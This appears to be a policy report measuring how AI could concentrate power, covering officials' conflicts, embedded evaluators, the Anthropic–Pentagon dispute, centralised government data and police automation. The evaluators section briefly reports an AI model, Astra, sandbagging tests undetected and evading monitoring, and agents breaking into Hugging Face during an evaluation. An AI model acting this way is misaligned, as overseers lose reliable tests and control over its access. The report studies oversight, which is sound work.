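A company's insiders would face weaker outside checks if the officials who oversee it profited from its success or expected to work there. American officials must disclose their investments, usually in broad bands of value. Conflict-of-interest law also bars most of them from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, but that law exempts the president and vice-president.

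David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received conflict-of-interest waivers. *The New York Times* found that he and his firm held at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. The count includes many small companies, and a single large holding could matter more than hundreds of minor ones. A better indicator would record the number of waivers, the value of the assets they cover and the decisions the official took part in.

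Movement between companies and government is harder to interpret, because governments need people who understand AI. Michael Kratsios, for example, came from the AI data company Scale AI to lead the White House's science and technology office. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, among them Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, who kept their company jobs. Holding both roles at once is a stronger sign of capture than changing jobs, because the person has a duty to both sides. A count of these cases should separate officials who buy from or regulate the company from those who do unrelated work.

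### What disclosure covers

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of corporate openness in AI, by checking whether developers disclose 100 items about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers also revised the items, so the two figures are not fully comparable. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Because the index measures how much a company publishes, a company could score well even if one person were in charge of everything and no one could restrain them.

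System cards are more useful for measuring the access gap, but their value depends on what developers choose to report. Anthropic reported when it first used Mythos Preview internally, but OpenAI did not report this for Astra. The date alone is not enough to assess the risk of capture, because developers often keep a "helpful-only" version for testing, without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Reporting how many people can use that version, and whether anyone records their requests, would help readers assess that risk more than another benchmark score would.

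California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to issue a public report when they release a new frontier model. They don't have to publish this report for a model they keep inside the company, but they must regularly give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will also require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

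California also requires an anonymous reporting channel and protects staff who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The act defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and financial damage. An engineer who discovered that the chief executive had private, unmonitored access to the best model might not be able to show that this access threatened any of those harms.

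Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could see more than either the public or the state. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier, during internal deployment. It cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Apollo sells evaluations and wants to become an embedded evaluator, but other evidence supports its argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff began using it widely, and that the most worrying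 behaviour appeared only later.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. The company considers details of its compute and training too sensitive to publish, but it intends to give evaluators deep access to its information. Their reports could so confirm that someone has checked how the company uses its compute, even if the figures stay secret.

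The arrangements have weaknesses. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's six-person team is far too small to audit a frontier developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should evaluate it.

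OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. All of these commitments are voluntary, so a company could end them if the findings became uncomfortable. An evaluator's sudden departure, or a report with far more deletions than the last one, would be a warning sign.

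Even with full access, evaluators could not be sure whether a model has a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability. It also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, and evaluators also need to establish who could have changed the training data and code.

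Evaluators may not be assigned to look for capture. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on AI systems that covertly pursue unintended goals and subvert their developers. A model that carried out a chief executive's secret orders would not be subverting its developer in this sense. To look for capture, evaluators would need a mandate to examine people as well as the model, including the executives who approved their access.

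## Government dependence on a single AI supplier

A government that uses a private company's AI model to analyse intelligence or pay benefits depends on that company's continued cooperation. Three measures of this dependence are the company's share of government AI spending, the share of critical functions that run on its model, and the time and cost of replacing it.

Spending on a supplier is the easiest measure of dependence to find, because many governments publish their contracts. Counting the functions that rely on the supplier is harder, because somebody has to trace which model each system uses, and agencies may not know. The time needed to replace the supplier matters most, because a refusal to provide service does harm only until a substitute works. A company that gets 2 per cent of the money can have far more leverage than one that gets 80 per cent, if an army would need a year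 to rebuild its targeting software without the first and an agency could replace the second in a weekend.

The old service may keep running for a while after a refusal, which reduces the harm:

time without service = time needed to replace the supplier − time the old service keeps running

If the result is zero or less, the government has enough time to switch.

### How to calculate a supplier's share of spending

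Analysts usually measure a supplier's share of US federal AI spending with USAspending.gov, a public database that lists each contract's agency, recipient, purpose and value. They pick a year, search for AI contracts by keyword and product code, and group each company's subsidiaries together. They then divide the money committed to the supplier under those contracts by the total committed to all suppliers.

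Estimates of a supplier's share of government business depend on which contract value the analyst uses. An obligation is money the government has committed, while a ceiling is the most it may spend. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, so each company had a quarter of the combined ceiling. But Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first model the military approved for classified networks, and that staff had adopted it widely.

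Resellers and subcontracts cause larger errors, because the database credits the money to whoever signed the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One such platform is Maven, which the data-analysis company Palantir built for intelligence and weapons targeting. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, parts of the software relied on Claude, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. A search for contracts with Anthropic would miss the department's use of Claude through Palantir.

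Bundled cloud deals can also hide dependence on an AI supplier. If an agency uses a model through its Amazon or Google cloud account, the contract may not show how much of the bill pays for the model. Near-free licences hide dependence even from an analyst who sees every payment. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, and OpenAI offered ChatGPT to executive agencies for $1 each. Thousands of officials could reorganise their work around such a licence while the supplier's share of spending stayed near zero.

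USAspending.gov omits classified contracts and publishes the Defense Department's other contracts after a 90-day delay. Spending data are therefore weakest for military and intelligence work, where a supplier's refusal could do the most damage.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* offers a partial remedy by defining an organisation's descendants as everyone it supplies, directly or through others. An army that buys only from Palantir can therefore still be a descendant of Anthropic, if public documents mention both Anthropic's deal with Palantir and Palantir's deal with the army.

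### Four contractors and one model

Suppose a government divides its AI budget equally among four contractors, which run its ten critical systems. All ten call the same model, M, from a fifth company.

| Contractor | Share of spending | Critical systems | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 4 for targeting | M |
| B | 25% | 2 for targeting | M |
| C | 25% | 3 for benefits | M |
| D | 25% | 1 for benefits | M |

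The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for spending is 2,500. All ten systems depend on M's developer, but it does not appear in the contract database because the contractors pay it.

The developer now announces that it will withdraw M in six months. Moving one system to another model takes three months of testing and certification, and the government has enough testers for two systems at a time, so moving all ten takes 15 months. When M stops working, four systems have moved. The other six return in pairs after three, six and nine months without service, a total loss of 36 system-months.

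If the government had already certified a second model for four of the systems, it would have only six left to move. Four of those six would be ready in time and the other two would each lose three months, so the total loss would fall to six system-months. The contractors' spending shares would be the same in both cases.

### Palantir and England's health service

England's National Health Service shows how a small contract can precede a large one. In March 2020 it paid Palantir £1 for initial work on a COVID-19 data store. A two-year contract for about £23 million followed that December. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years for a platform that hospitals use for tasks such as scheduling operations and planning discharges.

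In spring 2020, the NHS was already building planning tools on Palantir's software under a £1 deal, so Palantir's share of spending would have been close to zero. Palantir won the 2023 contract in a competition, so the £1 deal did not necessarily decide the outcome, but by then the company had more than three years' experience with NHS data.

The NHS controls the data and could move it elsewhere, but its staff would have to rebuild and retest the tools they had made with Palantir's software. The NHS could estimate how long that would take by moving one hospital's scheduling tool to another platform and timing the work.

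A foreign supplier's government can also cut off the service. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5. A European ministry that relied on the model would have lost access, even if both the ministry and Anthropic had wanted to continue.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities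 in mind. The department refused to let a supplier veto lawful operations.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February 2026. If it did not agree to his terms within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth's threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who had offered to help the Defense Department move to another supplier, refused publicly on 26 February.

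The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that needed time, including the department, up to six months. Hegseth barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Some agencies blocked Claude within hours of Trump's order. The health department was still telling employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not know how much it relied on Claude.

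Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government had denied the company due process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

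The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, and that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Under this ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use it.

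On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. Unless the full court intervenes, the Department of War will be free to exclude Claude at the start of December 2026.

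### What replacing Claude involved

In March the head of one government contractor told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, and others were delaying the change, hoping for a settlement. Palantir had to replace the model in Maven and rebuild parts of the software.

By June the Defense Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic. On 13 October, Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) reported that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer,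 had said Claude had "already been replaced" without affecting operations.

If Sankar is right, the replacement took at most seven and a half months from Trump's order. That is longer than the government allowed but much shorter than the contractor's estimate. Sankar had an interest in describing the change as painless, since his company carried out part of it. A better test would compare the systems' error rates and staff hours before and after the switch.

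The department also had time to prepare because Claude kept working. Anthropic could not alter or shut down models it had already delivered, so the immediate effect of its refusal was the loss of future versions. An agency that uses a model through the developer's servers would not have this protection.

The department remained dependent on suppliers after replacing Claude. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reports that the department made Maven an official long-term programme in March, which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. Palantir can replace the model inside Maven, but replacing Maven itself would be much harder for the department.

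An agency that has just replaced a supplier can also become dependent on it again when the supplier releases a new model. In April, while the department was removing Claude, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos. The substitutes for Claude may have matched its February capabilities but not Mythos's ability to find security flaws.

### Leverage over the state and leverage over the supplier

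Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for the risks of AI-driven power concentration. One danger is that a supplier can refuse a government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the department would have had to call the company for permission in real time.

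The concern is legitimate, because Amodei is unelected and a company that can withhold an essential service to prevent mass surveillance could also withhold it to win a tax break. But Anthropic had little leverage in this case. Its limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract, it could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and the department had other suppliers.

The other danger is that a government can punish a supplier for refusing. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to another model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters reported that lawyers expected defence contractors to comply with the ban even though it might fail in court. After customers had reacted to this broader threat,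 government lawyers described a much narrower restriction. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the designation at issue in California would not stop defence contractors from using Claude in their other work.

In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its Anthropic ruling, arguing that it would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On the evidence so far, the government had more power over Anthropic than the company had over it.

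A government that can replace a supplier quickly is safer from blackmail, but it can also get rid of a supplier that objects to an abuse. Having several suppliers does not restrain the government if they all accept the same orders. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. If every supplier accepts the clause, none will have a contractual right to refuse a lawful order, however many suppliers the department has.

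Observers could therefore track the share of critical functions covered by limits that the executive cannot waive alone. These limits can come from law as well as from companies. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance with AI, "all lawful uses" would exclude it for every supplier, and the protection would no longer depend on one company's ability to refuse.

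## Control of government data and AI systems by the executive

Officials who hold government records can refuse to share them with the executive, as long as it needs their permission to use them. Tax offices, health services, migration agencies and police forces usually keep separate files, so a minister who wants a full profile of a critic has to persuade several offices, and any of them can refuse, ask for a reason or warn somebody. If one office can search all the files together, the minister has to persuade only that one.

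Suppose each office has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an improper request, whatever the others do. With four offices, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one office. In practice the decisions are not independent. If a president can dismiss the heads of all four offices, requiring all four approvals may protect people little better than requiring one.

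Governments could combine records long before modern AI, but they needed staff to read them. A language model can summarise medical notes and police reports, match names that clerks spelled differently, and pick out people who fit a description, such as likely organisers of a protest. It can do this for millions of people, so combined records become more useful to a government while fewer officials see how the government uses them.

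### What to count

Five signs of centralised control over data can be counted:

- how many databases one office can search together, and how many people they cover
- how many approvals a search needs from people outside that office who can safely refuse
- what share of searches the system logs, and how many of those logs an outsider reads
- how many systems the government exempts from privacy law
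- how many inspectors and data-protection officials it dismisses, and how long their posts stay empty.

The number of linked government databases measures the capacity for abuse, so it can rise well before any abuse occurs. Dismissals of oversight officials, such as President Trump's removal of inspectors general in 2025, can also precede abuse. Logs usually provide evidence of abuse only after it has happened.

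### The United States since 2025

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), signed on 20 March, aimed to remove barriers between agencies' data, which it called "information silos", with the stated goals of reducing duplication and detecting overpayments and fraud. It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records for these purposes. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), adds that the government must also get data from every state programme with federal funding, including data in third-party databases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), introduced in December, would write the order into law, making it harder for a later president to reverse.

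Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day in office. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act* reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave 20 DOGE staff access to at least 14 systems between 20 January and 6 March 2025. Most of the systems held personal information, and nearly all the permissions were administrator-level. Some of OPM's own database administrators temporarily lost access. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act because nobody had shown that DOGE needed the data. She had not yet decided on a remedy. DOGE's temporary organisation expired in July 2026, but FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that the permanent U.S. DOGE Service continues.

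In summer 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289, according to Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026). The law allows the IRS to disclose an address for a criminal investigation if the request meets certain conditions, including that it already contains an address for the taxpayer. In February 2026 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had failed to confirm this about 42,695 times, or in 90 per cent of its disclosures. Law & Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information* reports that in other cases ICE had entered "Unknown Address" or the name of a jail, and the IRS sent the address anyway.

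ICE named the same person as its contact for all 1.28 million people. Checking each request for five minutes would have taken a clerk more than fifty years of full-time work. Automated matching avoided that work, but it also meant that no clerk checked the requests, and a clerk might have noticed the jails.

Two panels of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., have issued seemingly conflicting rulings on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. In February 2026, one panel refused to stop the sharing because the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request (FedScoop, *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*). On 8 September, another panel upheld a block on the procedure the two agencies had used, calling the automated review a "far cry" from how such sharing should work (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer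 data with ICE*). The IRS can still answer individual requests that meet the legal conditions.

The third programme, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), is still running. Congress created it in 1986 to check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) changed SAVE in 2025. DHS connected it to Social Security records, which cover many citizens born in the United States, and allowed state and local officials to check long lists of people at once. An official can now enter a voter's name, date of birth and part of a Social Security number. If the Social Security Administration finds a match, it sends the full number to DHS for DHS's own records, so state voter checks add to the data DHS holds on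 people.

A district court struck down the modified system on 22 June 2026, and the appeals court refused on 4 September to suspend that ruling. Three weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the ruling in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), which let the government use the system during the midterm elections. The majority thought a 1996 law probably allowed the data sharing. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the Court had never interpreted the relevant provisions and had ruled without full briefing or oral argument (Reichmann, *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*).

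In late 2026, the IRS procedure was blocked, SAVE was operating while the appeal continued, and OPM was waiting to learn what it must do. Reichmann also reports that the administration has built a "data lake" at the immigration service that combines Social Security numbers with biometric, tax, employment and medical records. Of these programmes, the data lake comes closest to the single searchable file that would remove the need for several offices to agree.

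These programmes are evidence of centralisation, and they create the linked records that a more capable AI system would need. They do not show that AI has concentrated power. The IRS matched names with taxpayer numbers, and SAVE returns simple matches and indicators. Ordinary database software could do both decades ago.

### Why joined data need not be a warning

Estonia connects its government databases more thoroughly than most countries. Since 2001 its agencies have exchanged data through X-Road. Each agency keeps its own database and decides which queries each other agency may make. Both agencies log each exchange. Estonians can see on the state's online portal which agencies have looked up their data in participating databases, and they can complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. Some searches, such as those in a criminal investigation, can stay hidden from them.

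| | Estonia's X-Road | IRS and ICE, 2025 | OPM and DOGE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one office could reach | Only the answers that each database owner allows | Addresses, on request | At least 14 systems, mostly as administrator |
| Who had to approve | The owner of each database | The IRS, without checking each request | OPM, without evidence of need |
| Who examined the use | The agencies, the inspectorate and the people concerned | Judges, after a lawsuit | OPM itself, in May and June 2026 |

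A count of connected databases would probably make Estonia look worse than the United States, although Estonian officials have more reason to expect that someone will notice an improper search. OPM also had logs, but it reviewed them more than fourteen months after giving DOGE access. MeriTalk reports that the review found no sign that DOGE staff had copied or sent the plaintiffs' data outside OPM. This finding may well be right, but OPM was checking its own conduct, and people with administrator rights can often alter or delete logs.

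Estonia's safeguards work better against individual officials who misuse data than against a government determined to do so. If a nurse looks up a neighbour's records, the neighbour can see this in the portal, but a parliamentary majority could pass a law that authorises political searches and exempts them from the portal. The signs to watch in Estonia are therefore new exemptions and pressure on the inspectorate, rather than new connections between databases.

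### Notices, audits and court files

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires American agencies to publish a notice when they create or significantly change a system of personal records. For many kinds of data matching between agencies, a separate law requires a published notice and a written agreement with an expiry date. Researchers can use these documents to list which databases the government has joined and for what purpose, and to measure the time between a programme's launch and its notice. A notice that appears only after the system is running gives the public no chance to object beforehand. In the SAVE case, the district court agreed with the plaintiffs that the government had not followed the Privacy Act's procedures.

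Audits can check whether the notices are accurate. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes an inspector general's review of five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data quality tests. All five drew on a data warehouse whose web page advises staff not to rely on it for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to finish the missing assessments by November 2026.

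Court filings are the most informative source, because judges can order agencies to hand over evidence. Lawsuits revealed how many DOGE staff had access to OPM's systems and that ICE's requests included jail addresses. But the final OPM ruling came 21 months after DOGE first gained access, and people can sue only if they know that something has happened.

Government use of AI may leave fewer records for courts to examine. The National Archives has advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency might therefore keep the letter denying someone a benefit but not the questions an official asked a model about that person.

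### The federal inventories of AI uses

Civilian agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year. The latest list, for 2025, contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The article reports a 105 per cent increase from 1,757 in 2024, but FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives a fuller 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the increase 69 per cent.

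The 70 per cent rise in disclosed AI uses in 2025 overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency told FedScoop was due to a change in reporting (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total rose by about 51 per cent. The count also includes uses that agencies are still developing or have already retired, and a chatbot that drafts emails can count the same as a system that selects people for investigation.

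The exclusions matter more for power concentration than the total. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the inventory. Other agencies leave out most basic and applied research, as well as AI that is part of a national security system. They may also withhold uses that the law protects from disclosure, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The inventories also omit AI that agencies used through DOGE, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

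Changes to the risk categories have removed some AI uses from closer scrutiny. In 2024 agencies had to flag any use that could "control or significantly influence" a decision about people's rights or safety, but in 2025 they had to flag a use as high-impact only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision. A model that ranks suspects for a detective can fall outside the new definition because the detective formally makes the decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

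The inventory also lags behind actual use. The FBI listed 50 AI uses in January 2026, but FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer later put the number of approved uses at 139. The rest will appear in the next annual list. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the disclosures by DHS, which runs SAVE and includes ICE, fall short of even the administration's own minimal standards.

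Even a complete inventory would miss most of the five signs. Agencies must report whether an AI use involves personal information and whether affected people can appeal, but OMB does not ask which other agencies' databases the system can search, how many people can use it or who reads the logs. Adding these three questions would make the inventory far more useful as a warning.

### Fraud control or a seizure of control

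Governments have good reasons to use AI to analyse their records, and sometimes to link those records together. The agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the agency runs about 250 models daily to find suspicious bills. The agency says it recovered $14 for every $1 it spent on fraud prevention in the 2024 financial year, and that a new anti-fraud team saved nearly $2 billion in its first year.

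These are the agency's own figures, and they mostly support using AI on its own claims rather than joining different agencies' files. A better argument for joining data is that one agency often cannot know what another has recorded. For example, the Treasury reported in January 2025 that it had recovered over $31 million in five months by checking payments against Social Security's full list of deaths. Congress had authorised the access for three years. The Treasury needed to know only who had died, not people's medical histories or whether they had protested.

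POGO, a group that monitors government, argues that the order against information silos is meant to serve deportation at the expense of privacy, rather than to improve efficiency. The order's wording cannot show whether this is true, since an honest anti-fraud programme and a pretext would both cite fraud. Comparing the data an office receives with its task is more informative. An investigator looking for duplicate payments needs names, dates and amounts. If she also receives medical notes, or administrator rights that let her change the records, her stated task does not explain her access.

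Using a system for a new purpose is another warning sign, particularly if the legislature did not approve the change. SAVE was built to check eligibility for benefits and was later used to check the citizenship of voters. The new use may be lawful and even useful to election officials, but its effect depends on how often the system fails to recognise citizens. Suppose a state checks 5 million registered voters, of whom 500 are not citizens, and the system fails to confirm 1 per cent of the citizens. The state would then ask about 50,000 citizens for proof in order to find at most 500 non-citizens. A government that wanted accurate voter rolls would publish the error rate and the number of citizens who lost their registration, while one that wanted fewer opponents to vote would have a reason to keep both figures secret.

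The clearest evidence comes from refusals, such as the resignation of the acting head of the IRS over the agreement with ICE, which suggests that an internal check was under strain. On SAVE, the government lost in two courts and appealed to a third, as any litigant may. Social Security data may be a more serious case. A Maryland judge is allowing the plaintiffs to gather evidence on allegations that DOGE ignored her orders to stop accessing the data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. If the allegations are true, privacy notices and logs would not have been enough to stop the executive from using the data against a court order.

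## How much military and police work is automated

A government that wants to clear protesters from a square or arrest a rival needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to act, and any of them can refuse. A leader with obedient AI systems would need fewer of these people, so the indicator to track is how many people must cooperate before an order takes effect.

### When soldiers and police refuse

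*Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* notes that military and government elites, rather than protesters, have removed most dictators. Nearly 60 per cent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign.

When protesters win, the security forces have often stopped obeying orders. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. The study counts only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, not individual desertions. Such breakdowns occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones. In an interview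 published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth gives the example of Serbia, where crowds filled Belgrade in October 2000 after Slobodan Milošević falsely claimed to have won an election, and the police largely let them through. Chenoweth thinks large crowds matter because they can change the loyalty of the people a ruler depends on.

The figures do not prove that defections caused the victories. Soldiers may desert because they can already see who is winning, and nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no mass defections. Researchers also tend to miss campaigns that a government crushed early. What makes soldiers defect is also unsettled. *Disaggregating Defection* calls the evidence that nonviolent protest encourages it "limited and mixed", and finds an effect only for certain kinds of disloyalty.

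Two armies of the same size can differ greatly in how likely they are to refuse orders. The Peace Science Digest summarises research on countries that divide their forces into specialised branches. In an average country, the likelihood of a defection in a given year of an opposition campaign was 76 per cent with minimal specialisation and 14 per cent with a moderate amount.

In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, Nepstad (2013) argues that mutiny depends especially on whether troops benefit from the regime and whether they think it is fragile. Neither factor applies to a drone, so it has no basis for refusing orders unless its designers build one in.

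### Four measures applied to one police unit

Analysts could measure automation by the share of tasks that machines do, the staff needed per unit of activity, the share of spending that goes to autonomous systems, or the number of people able to stop an operation. These measures can give very different impressions of how automated a force is.

A police unit of 200 officers handles 1,000 jobs a day. Clearing a square takes 60 per cent of its strength, so at least 120 officers have to take part. The city replaces them with machines run by 20 operators and 2 supervisors, and can set up the controls in two ways:

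- With fixed controls, each operator alone commands a twentieth of the machines, and both supervisors must approve an operation. Clearing the square takes 12 operators and 2 supervisors.
- With transferable controls, either supervisor can approve an operation and hand all the machines to one operator. Clearing the square takes two people.

A neighbouring city keeps its 200 officers and buys expensive drones that can only film.

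| | 200 officers | 200 officers and filming drones | 22 staff, fixed controls | 22 staff, transferable controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs done by machines | 0% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Staff per 100 daily jobs | 20 | 20 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Spending on machines | 0% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Fewest people who can clear the square | 120 | 120 | 14 | 2 |

The city with the filming drones looks most dangerous by spending, although its mayor still needs 120 officers. The share of jobs and the staffing ratio both identify the automated units but don't distinguish between them. Only the last row does, by counting the smallest group that can carry out the order, because nobody outside that group can prevent it. A person with a stop button doesn't add to this count if a supervisor can override the button.

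If each person independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing to clear the square by force, the operation would go ahead about 0.3 per cent of the time with 200 officers, 6 per cent with fixed controls and 75 per cent with transferable controls.

If only one person in five would refuse an order, the 200 officers would almost certainly carry it out, but the unit with fixed controls would do so only 63 per cent of the time, because either supervisor can block it. A small unit with vetoes that cannot be bypassed can therefore be a better check than a large obedient one. But a ruler who appoints the supervisors can choose people who will not use their veto. If the controls are transferable, he needs only two loyal people among the 22.

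### Forces at home and the software that commands them

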